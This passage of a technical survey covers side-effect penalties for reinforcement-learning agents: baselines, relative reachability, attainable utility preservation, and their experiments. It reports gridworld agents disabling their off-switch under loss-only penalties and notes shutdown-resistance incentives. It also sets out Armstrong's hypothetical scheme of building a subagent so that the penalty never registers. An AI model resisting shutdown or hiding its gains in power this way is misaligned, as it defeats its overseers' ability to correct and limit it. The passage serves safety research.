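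The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both good and bad offsetting, while the inaction baseline allows both. Offsetting is bad when it undoes an effect that was the purpose of the task, such as saving the vase from the belt. It is good when it undoes a side effect, such as the door being left open after the agent goes through it.

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to stop the agent from undoing the task. The designer gives a reward of 1 at every step in which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. From step 4 on, keeping the vase earns 17 − 8.5 = 8.5, and letting it break by step 6 earns 2 − 1 = 1. They think it is fair to ask this of the designer, since a reward function is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve.

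Lindner and colleagues find three faults with it:

- The states after the task is complete may contain side effects of their own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them.
- Many tasks have no state that marks them as finished, and reward accumulates along the way.
- An agent that goes on earning after its work is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

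The incentive to resist shutdown is a serious problem in a capable system, where the off-switch is supposed to work if other safeguards fail, though it hardly matters in a gridworld.

If the designer can't rewrite the reward this way, Krakovna's forum post describes a hybrid in which the inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the vase example, the agent receives a reward of 50 at step 4, and from then on the baseline is a world with the vase safely off the belt. The agent then gets no penalty for keeping the vase intact and a penalty of 0.5 a step if it breaks it. In the door example, the agent gets no reward before it reaches the shop, so the baseline is still the house with its door closed, and the agent closes the door. The hybrid handles both cases, but only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the agent got a small reward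 for every step towards the shop, the baseline would restart at every step and the open door would become part of it.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider another compromise. The agent chooses a whole policy for a fixed number of steps and compares its result with that of doing nothing over the same period. The agent can then offset its effects only within that period, and effects that appear later are not penalized. They argue that undoing something recent is often harmless or welcome, while undoing something old can do serious damage because other people may have made decisions that rely on it.

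Lindner and colleagues prefer to decide which effects the agent may offset with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave alone whatever results from reaching the goal, and could offset the rest. In the vase example, "vase survives" results from the goal and "door open" does not. This matches the intuition well, but someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how the method would work for tasks without a distinct goal.

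The inaction baseline also has the practical drawback that computing it requires the number of steps since the start, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. This is a problem because standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the present state contains everything relevant to the reward. Krakovna suggests either drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout or comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction once, at the beginning. The second option requires a model of everything the agent might do, not only of what happens when it does nothing.

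### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of this assumes that a no-op is harmless, as it is for a cleaning robot but not for a car. In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues point out that doing nothing at almost any moment on a winding road leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for side effects that would also occur in the crash, so it has no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car.

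With a distance that counts every difference, the penalty gives the agent a reason to spill the coffee, which is worse than indifference. In the baseline, the car is wrecked and the coffee is on the floor. If the car being whole has a weight of 1 and the coffee being in its cup has a weight of 0.1, driving on carefully gives a deviation of 1.1, while driving on and spilling the coffee gives 1.0. Spilling the coffee lowers the penalty because it makes the outcome slightly more like the crash.

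The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because at every bend it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from that point on, which would crash the car. With the inaction baseline, a parked car stays parked. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver at speed, and then doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. The 2016 example of the robot that drops its box when it stops is the same problem on a smaller scale.

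Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it did not cause. Both positions make sense for the sushi, where the default is harmless and not the agent's doing. They conflict on the winding road, where the agent is driving and the default is a crash. It is hard to see why a crash that only the agent's own inattention would cause should be the standard for judging its other actions.

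The obvious fix is a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. An expert can write a safe controller for a particular vehicle, though this takes work. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested training a simple policy to replace the no-op at each step, so that the penalty would guide improvements on that policy. This is close to penalizing the distance between the agent's policy and a trusted one.

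### Environments in which every action changes a great deal

Some environments are so sensitive that any action, however careful, leads to a future very different from the one in which the agent did not act. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which may eventually alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and change who is born.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty in such an environment pushes the agent towards doing nothing. In the earlier robot example, the straight route through the vase was worth 6.56 and the detour 5.31. If any movement adds 10 to the deviation through its effects on the weather, and breaking the vase adds 1 more, the robot prefers the detour to the straight route only when λ is above 1.25. But the detour is worth more than standing still only when 5.31 − 10λ is positive, which requires λ below 0.53. No λ satisfies both conditions,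 so the robot stands still at λ = 1.3 and breaks the vase at λ = 0.5.

They add that this matters most when ordinary actions, such as walking, have huge consequences. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, a penalty that blocks them does little harm to normal work. The problem also grows with the agent's ability to predict. A simple robot isn't penalized for its effect on the weather because it can't foresee it, while an agent with a powerful physics simulator is penalized for every gust. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. Coarser variables help somewhat, but changes in the weather show up in those too.

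Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities is more promising here, because an action with unpredictable effects on the weather does not change the probability of rain.

Randomness causes trouble even without chaos. In another example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the baseline is an average, in which the vase is 0.9 whole. When the person is about to break the vase, letting it happen gives a deviation of 0.9 and preventing it gives 0.1, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would like the baseline to be what that particular person was going to do. A simulator can provide this by replaying the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it outside simulation. The problem arises because an actual outcome is compared with an average. Comparing two probabilities estimated beforehand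 would avoid it, since the vase survives with probability 0.9 both under inaction and under a plan that leaves the person alone.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper also gives a different reason for caring about side effects: somebody may want the agent to do another task in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. So Krakovna and colleagues replace the penalty with an extra reward for how well the agent could carry out an unknown future task. Every possible state is the goal of one such task, and all are equally likely. In state $s_T$ the extra reward is

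$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T)$$

Here β sets the importance of future tasks, $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $V_i^*$ is its value. The value is $\gamma^n$ if the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the goal, and 0 if it can never reach it. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, which treats each step as having a small chance of being the last.

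By itself, this reward again gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Future tasks that involve the sushi are impossible once someone has eaten it, so the agent gains by taking the dish away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and run it from the start for as many steps as the agent has acted, which gives a second state $s'_T$. They then imagine two agents heading for the same goal, the real one from $s_T$ and a reference agent from $s'_T$. The task gives a reward only when both have reached the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other.

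In an environment without randomness, if the agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. With γ = 0.9, the filter works like this:

| Future task and what the agent has done | Agent's steps | Reference agent's steps | Value without baseline | Value with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase; vase left whole | 4 | 4 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
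| Flowers in the vase; vase broken | Never | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving the sushi; dish taken from the person | 3 | Never | 0.729 | 0 |
| Moving the sushi; dish left alone | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

The agent still loses 0.656 for breaking the vase, but it now gains nothing by taking the sushi or by being able to reach a goal sooner than the reference agent. In this setting, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

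The paper also defines an incentive to interfere in a way that lets one prove whether it exists. The incentive exists if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero and only the extra reward remains. Without randomness, no such policy exists, because $\max(n,n')$ is never smaller than $n'$, so the agent cannot raise a task's value above what it gets by following the baseline.

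Krakovna and colleagues tested Q-learning agents on a version of Sushi in which interfering required a longer route, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and a box-pushing task. They also used variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and may push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The agent that computed future tasks exactly interfered with the sushi in every episode when it had no baseline policy, despite the detour, but never when it had one. With the baseline policy, it also caused no side effects in the environments where the exact method could run. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state protected the vase but failed in Sokoban. Collecting a coin there already makes a return impossible, so pushing boxes against walls doesn't reduce the reward further.

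The exact method ran out of memory on the Sokoban variant with three boxes. An approximation with a small neural network could handle it, but less reliably. It averaged 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. In Sushi, the approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline policy and 0.05 times with it. The baseline made no difference to the number of side effects in the other environments, as one would expect, because it is meant only to filter out outcomes the agent didn't cause.

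These results date from 2020 and come from very small grids. The method also takes the baseline policy as given. Since it runs that policy from the start of the episode, it allows offsetting and relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting.

### The baselines side by side

The table includes the main variants, since a designer who rejects all three standard baselines will probably end up with one of them.

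| Baseline | What it assumes | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world was in good order when the agent began and nothing else needs to change it | The agent stops people and natural processes from changing things |
| Inaction from the start | What would have happened without the agent is an acceptable default | The agent undoes its own task after collecting the reward |
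| Stepwise inaction | Doing nothing for one step is harmless, and the world adjusts to what the agent has already done | The agent leaves the door open or runs the red light, because the harm is already part of the baseline |
| Inaction, restarted at each reward | Rewards are rare and mark completed parts of the task | With frequent small rewards, the agent has no reason to undo earlier effects |
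| Inaction over a fixed window | Effects worth undoing appear within the window | Later harm costs nothing, and unwanted offsetting can still occur inside the window |
| A trusted controller in place of the no-op | The controller behaves safely in every state the agent may reach | Any harm the controller would also cause costs nothing |

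## Choosing how to measure the difference

After choosing a baseline state $s'_t$, the designer still has to choose a deviation measure *d* for the penalty formula. A weighted list of features would work, but someone would have to assign a weight to every vase and door. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. tried to avoid this by comparing what the agent could still do from the current state with what it could do from the baseline state.

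### From one lost state to many

If policy π takes $N_\pi(x;y)$ steps to get from state $x$ to state $y$, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of $y$ from $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

and unreachability as

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor that applies only to reachability. Suppose it is 0.9. If the agent has moved a chair and needs three steps to restore the baseline, *R* is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the deviation is 0.271. If it has broken a vase, it can never restore the baseline, so *R* is 0 and the deviation is 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, *R* is the probability of ever restoring the baseline, however many steps that takes, so the deviation for moving the chair is 0.

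The deviation can't go above 1, and it stays at 1 after the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

*Relative reachability* replaces the single baseline state with all the states in the environment, $z_1$ to $z_M$, and averages the loss of reachability over them:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t;z_i) - R(s_t;z_i)\big)$$

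Suppose a room has *n* vases that the agent can break but not mend, and $\gamma_r = 1$. Each vase is whole or broken, so the room has $2^n$ states. While every vase is whole, the agent can reach all $2^n$ states. After it breaks *k* vases, it can reach only the $2^{n-k}$ states in which those *k* are broken. It has lost $1 - 2^{-k}$ of the states, for any *n*.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
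|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further vase adds half the penalty of the one before. This can produce a bad all-or-nothing choice. Suppose breaking a vase saves the agent time worth 0.1, λ is 2, and each breakage is penalized once. The penalty for the first vase is 1, far more than the 0.1 gained, so the agent would not break a single vase. But if thirty vases stand in the way, breaking all of them gains 3 for a total penalty of slightly less than 2, so the agent would break all thirty.

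Relative reachability also implicitly gives more weight to objects that have more possible conditions in the designer's description. A vase has two conditions here, so breaking it makes half the states unreachable. If the same room has a chair that can stand in ten places, gluing it to the floor makes nine tenths of them unreachable. The measure therefore rates gluing the chair as worse than breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but it reintroduces some of the value judgements the measure was meant to avoid.

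*Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over its future state, much like a count of the options it has left. Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost empowerment because it misses cases where the agent loses some options but gains others. In their two-vase example, suppose the second vase is broken in the baseline, and the agent has saved it but broken the first. Either way, the agent can reach two of the room's four states. A count of options shows no change, while relative reachability gives 0.25 because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken.

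### The Box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested sensitivity to the size of an effect in a gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never retrieve it. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

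With all three baselines, unreachability scored 0, the same as having no penalty, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, the score for the safe route.

Unreachability failed because neither push is strictly reversible. Even when the agent can return the box to its old square, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it never recovers the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable.

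### The general form

Attainable utility uses reward functions where relative reachability uses states. The designer chooses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which have nothing to do with the agent's actual pay. For each function *r*, $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state *s* if it devoted itself to *r*. The deviation is the average change in these values:

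$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Krakovna and colleagues point out that both measures have the same general form:

$$d_{VD}(s_t;s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

| Part of the formula | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of value *x* | Every state | A chosen set of reward functions |
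| Value $V_x(s)$ | How easily the agent can reach state *x* from *s* | The most reward *x* the agent could get from *s* |
| Weight $w_x$ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| Summary *f(d)* | max(*d*, 0), which counts losses only | \|*d*\|, which counts every change |

Attainable utility measures the same abilities as relative reachability if the designer creates one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can't reach the same state twice in an episode. The choice of *f* is independent of the other design choices, so a designer can count all changes in reachability, or only losses of attainable utility. Much of what people attribute to one measure or the other comes from *f*.

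### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues turned the idea into a learning method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It compares the agent's action with the no-op ∅ at each step, using the Q-values of *n* auxiliary rewards:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

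Suppose the robot at the door has three auxiliary rewards and these Q-values:

| | No-op | Break the vase | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Auxiliary reward 2 | 8 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Auxiliary reward 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Penalty divided by scale (20) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The second auxiliary reward happens to depend on the vase, so breaking the vase reduces the reward the robot can earn from 8 to 3. The detour changes each value a little, as almost any movement does.

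Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 100, the penalty and the scale both grow a hundredfold and the ratio stays at 0.25. But adding a constant to the rewards changes the ratio. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises each Q-value by 10 without changing the best behaviour. The penalty for the vase is still 5, but the scale rises from 20 to 50, so the ratio falls to 0.1. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem by dividing by the penalty of some mild action. The sum in the original formula also requires positive auxiliary rewards. Dividing by the scale is still a standard choice, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the penalty and the scale in the same way.

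The agent learns all these Q-values together. After taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in $s_{next}$, it updates each auxiliary estimate by

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s_{next},a') - Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

where the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. It then updates the Q-values for its actual behaviour by the same rule, with $R_{AUP}$ as the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that under the usual conditions for Q-learning all these estimates converge, even though the penalty keeps shifting while the agent learns.

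In the vase example, suppose the robot starts with the mistaken estimate that breaking the vase leaves the second auxiliary value at 8. It breaks one, receives an auxiliary reward of 0.3, and reaches a state whose best achievable value is 3. With γ = 0.9, the new target is 0.3 + 2.7 = 3. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 5.5, and after a second breakage to 4.25. The robot learns what vases are worth by breaking them, which is fine in a simulator but destroys real vases in a house. Turner and colleagues say that they are concerned with how the agent behaves after training, and that a designer should be able to combine AUP with methods for safe training.

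### Counting losses or every change

Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because people have to be able to correct the agent, even though a designer has no obvious reason to mind if the robot becomes more capable. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off because its reward was wrong. After shutdown it can earn no reward, so its three auxiliary values in the baseline are all 0. If it disables the switch, they are 10, 8 and 2. A penalty on losses alone is then 0, because the agent has lost nothing compared with being off, while a penalty on all change is 20 before scaling.

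Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where an off-switch ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses but left it alone when the penalty counted all change. The result depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern didn't appear in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

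With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every measure. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumed an environment without randomness.

A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. A robot that clears a blocked corridor makes many places easier to reach and is penalized for each one. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all change can discourage desirable effects more than penalizing only losses does.

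Recent papers differ on whether to penalize changes in both directions or only negative ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the absolute value, on the grounds that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate, which compares an action with a reference action. One of its examples is surgery for an early-stage patient, which may leave the patient worse off than a less invasive treatment would.

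For medical decisions, counting only harm seems right, because nobody wants to penalize a treatment for working better than the alternative. The argument for counting gains applies to agents whose actions can affect their own survival and influence, whereas the program that recommends the treatment can't disable its own off-switch.

### Which parts of AUP are necessary

To find out which of their design choices mattered, Turner and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. They used five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

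- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner for good.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable its off-switch.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each made by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for every state. Agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed their current best policy for 2,000 more.

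| Agent | Failed in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP (stepwise baseline, rollouts, all change) | None | |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | Correction | A one-step comparison misses most of the effect of disabling the switch |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference | At the λ used, the penalty is too weak to protect the switch; the agent also stops the pallet |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Offset | It puts the vase back to stop the repeated penalty |
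| AUP counting losses only | Correction | Avoiding shutdown loses nothing |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | Correction, Offset | Both of the last two reasons |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction | It heads straight for the goal |

The comparison doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. When Turner and colleagues gave AUP those features one at a time, it failed the same two tests. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted all change.

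The two papers' results also seem to conflict on the starting-state baseline, which protected the off-switch in Krakovna and colleagues' test but not in Turner and colleagues'. The penalty weight, λ, probably explains the difference. Krakovna and colleagues reported the best result from eight weights, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 for these variants and found that the starting-state baseline protected the switch only when λ was above 1.

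The most surprising result is that five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions were enough to prevent side effects, with almost no information about what those side effects were. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to earn one reward tends to be able to earn others. Pushing a crate into a corner makes so many states unreachable that almost any random reward function loses some of its best ones. If the abilities to earn different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of functions to find one that protected the crate.

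The discount factor γ also affected performance. With a low γ, an auxiliary value depends mainly on the squares next to the agent, so every step changes it and the agent is penalized just for walking around. The best value in Options was about 0.996. With γ closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values, and its performance dropped.

These results are from 2019, and the full version of AUP relied on a perfect model to simulate what would happen after each action. The version that learned everything from experience failed Correction, the test most relevant to whether people can stop a misbehaving agent.

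### The cost of computing each measure

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A room with 36 squares and ten objects, each in one of two conditions, has 36 × 2¹⁰ = 36,864 states and therefore about 1.36 billion pairs. In the same room, an AUP agent with five actions and 30 auxiliary rewards stores 36,864 × 5 × 30, or about 5.5 million, Q-values. With five auxiliary rewards, it stores fewer than a million. Adding one more such object doubles the number of Q-values and quadruples the number of pairs.

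Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form of relative reachability is not practical beyond gridworlds. Their agents used experience to build a table of distances between states. After each move from state A to state B, an agent updated the distance from every state from which it could reach A to every state it could reach from B. This method works only if actions have predictable results. For larger environments, the researchers suggest computing reachability for some representative states, or giving credit for reaching a state similar to the target.

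A different approach is to learn directly which changes are hard to reverse. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a function, called the h-potential, that tends to rise when the agent makes a change it can't easily undo. The penalty is the expected rise. It takes little compute to evaluate, but like the undiscounted forms of reachability, it ignores any change the agent could reverse.

For AUP, the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that relate to the work. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with the factory's equipment. When it later gets a more ambitious job, the Q-functions from those three tasks become its auxiliary set. The robot is then penalized for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone listing the ways it could do so. This example was speculative,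 but it is probably the most practical form of the idea for an agent that already has a history of tasks. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AUP also worked with little extra computation in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

### Abilities that belong to someone else

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises both AUP and the future-task method for protecting only the agent's own future options. Suppose a household robot locks the medicine cabinet and keeps the key. The robot can still reach the medicine, so its penalty is almost zero, but the family can no longer get in. Turner and colleagues would reply that the designer will correct the agent's reward later, and that the agent can then open the cabinet for everyone. That works if the correction comes in time and the robot is still under someone's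 control.

### The subagent objection

If the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, the agent has a reason to have something else act for it. In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong published a series of LessWrong posts about an agent that builds a *subagent*, a second machine that acts on its behalf.

His first example is in the post *Appendix*. A robot has to make sure that a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor gets pressed. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one permanently gains the ability to go anywhere. The designer wants to prevent that, so the single auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. If the red button gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the robot's auxiliary value is 0.9³ = 0.729 when it is two moves from a teleporter and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is one move away. Each step from two moves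 away to one changes the value by 0.081. If λ is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

The penalty stops working if parts for a second robot are lying nearby. The first robot can assemble them while staying two moves from a teleporter, so its auxiliary value never changes and the construction incurs no penalty. It then takes the no-op forever, which has zero penalty by definition under the stepwise baseline. Meanwhile, the second robot, acting as its subagent, walks into a teleporter and presses the blue button. If the first robot has to be there in person, the subagent can carry it. Building the subagent is the better plan for the agent whenever walking would take more than a few turns longer than building.

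*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives the general reason this works. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it, even without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that has made itself unable to turn while walking can walk past a forbidden button without becoming any more able to press it.

With the inaction baseline, the trick is harder but still possible. In Armstrong's main example, the agent starts eight moves from the red button and would be penalized for getting any closer. Its only route to the blue button without a penalty is a winding corridor of 28 moves. A subagent can take the direct route in nine moves without a penalty, because the penalty depends on how quickly the first agent could get the red button pressed, which is still eight moves. Building the subagent gets the reward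 sooner if it takes fewer than 19 moves. If it takes five and γ is 0.9, the reward is worth 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23 instead of 0.9²⁸ = 0.05.

The agent has to give up some control over the subagent for this to work. If the subagent would obey the command "go south!" while standing next to the red button, the first agent could get the button pressed in one move, and the penalty would reflect that.

Armstrong found that, with the inaction baseline, a subagent lets the agent gain more power than the penalty is meant to allow, but doesn't let it lose abilities without being penalized. For example, if the agent has only one set of legs and gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, and a penalty on lost ability applies. Relative reachability therefore still largely works, since it is meant to preserve options, while AUP mostly fails to limit power. With the stepwise baseline,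 a subagent undermines every measure. *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, another post in the series, extends this result to measures that compare facts about the world without referring to the agent's abilities.

Of the combinations, relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses resists subagents best, and its undiscounted form also avoided offsetting in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. But the same combination led the agent to disable its off-switch. Penalizing gains as well protects the switch, but a subagent can hide gains.

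### Proposed repairs

An obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities along with the agent's. But the designer then has to define a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can. Suppose the agent sends a boulder rolling down the corridor instead. The boulder's momentum stops it from turning towards the red button, just as a subagent's program would, and it is hard to say why only one of them should count as a subagent.

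Longer rollouts help only if they simulate what the agent will actually do. If they simulate some other policy, the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's measured abilities while the agent follows that policy and to act without restriction otherwise. The subagent then looks harmless in the rollout. If the rollout simulates inaction and the agent really does nothing afterwards, the subagent can't tell the rollout from reality and stays restricted, much as it does with the inaction baseline.

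A reader of the post traced the loophole to the no-op term, $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, and suggested that without it, the agent would have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Turner disagreed and thought deleting the term might be a decent idea when the agent can't observe everything.

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the underlying question "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". His main proposal was to drop the auxiliary rewards and penalize the agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. He reasoned that an agent seeks power in order to do better at its task, so it couldn't hide the gain from a measure of that ability. Armstrong replied with another program for the subagent. If the agent finishes building the subagent on schedule, the subagent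 holds the agent back for one turn and then starts on the task. If the agent finishes one turn late, the subagent starts at once. Pausing for a turn therefore doesn't change the expected reward, so each step of the construction is worth the same as a no-op and the penalty is again zero.

This argument is still hypothetical, since nobody has shown a trained agent building a subagent to reduce its penalty. The robots in the gridworlds had no way to build one. With many auxiliary rewards, a subagent would also have to keep many values steady at once. Armstrong answers that it wouldn't need to do so perfectly, because most useful work incurs some penalty anyway and the subagent only has to make it smaller. Building a subagent would also be much easier for an agent that works with software, since starting a second program may take a single command.

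No repair has fully solved the problem. In his 2022 thesis, Turner claims that AUP reduces an agent's impact, but says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi uses an extension of AUP, based on the agent's beliefs, as only one of five parts of the agent's objective. The others are deference to people, preserving access to the off-switch, truthfulness and a bounded task reward. The weights are far enough apart that no improvement in a lower-ranking part can make up for a loss in a higher one. Because a separate term protects the off-switch, that protection doesn't depend on whether the impact penalty counts gains.

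## Setting the weight of the penalty

After choosing a baseline and a deviation measure, the designer sets the penalty weight λ, which determines how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of impact. In the AUP example, breaking the vase had a scaled penalty of 0.25 and taking the detour had one of 0.02. If the short route earns 0.05 more task reward, the detour scores higher overall when 0.23λ is greater than 0.05, which means λ must be above about 0.22.

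There is also an upper limit, because even the detour has some impact. Suppose the detour earns a task reward of 1. It is then worth 1 − 0.02λ, and above λ = 50 the robot does better by standing still. In general, if the fast and careful ways of doing a task earn $r_f$ and $r_c$ and have impacts $d_f$ and $d_c$, the agent chooses the careful way when

$$\frac{r_f - r_c}{d_f - d_c} < \lambda < \frac{r_c}{d_c}$$

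This range can be empty. In the earlier example where any movement affected the weather, λ had to be both above 1.25 and below 0.53.

Lindner and colleagues point out that λ usually also has to convert impact into the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying both the task reward and λ by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A designer who switches the reward from dollars to cents therefore has to change a λ of 0.3 to 30. If λ stays at 0.3, the short route gains 5 in reward and adds about 0.07 to the penalty, so the robot breaks the vase.

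Some designers may find a limit on impact easier to think about than a penalty weight. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which a penalized agent behaves like one with a fixed limit on impact. A limit of 0.1 on the scaled penalty rules out breaking the vase and allows the detour, as does any λ from 0.22 to 50. But the weight that matches a limit changes with the task. If the short route gained 0.5 instead of 0.05, the limit could stay at 0.1, but λ would have to be above 2.2.

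### Starting high

Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty weight λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. In their gridworlds, a weight that is too high is easy to find, because an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the task.

This follows from the way AUP scales the penalty. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after that. In the vase example, the auxiliary values under the no-op were 10, 8 and 2, and all three drop to 0 at the goal. The penalty and the scale are both 20, so their ratio is 1, as it would be for any positive auxiliary rewards. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses λ, which leaves 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67 and −0.2 at a λ of 1.2.

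The threshold is 1 only because the task reward is 1 and the episode ends at the goal. If the task reward were 50, the threshold would be 50.

The same threshold was a problem for the model-free version of AUP, which left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those weights it would not reach the goal in the other gridworlds either, so no single weight made it useful while also keeping it from interfering with the off-switch.

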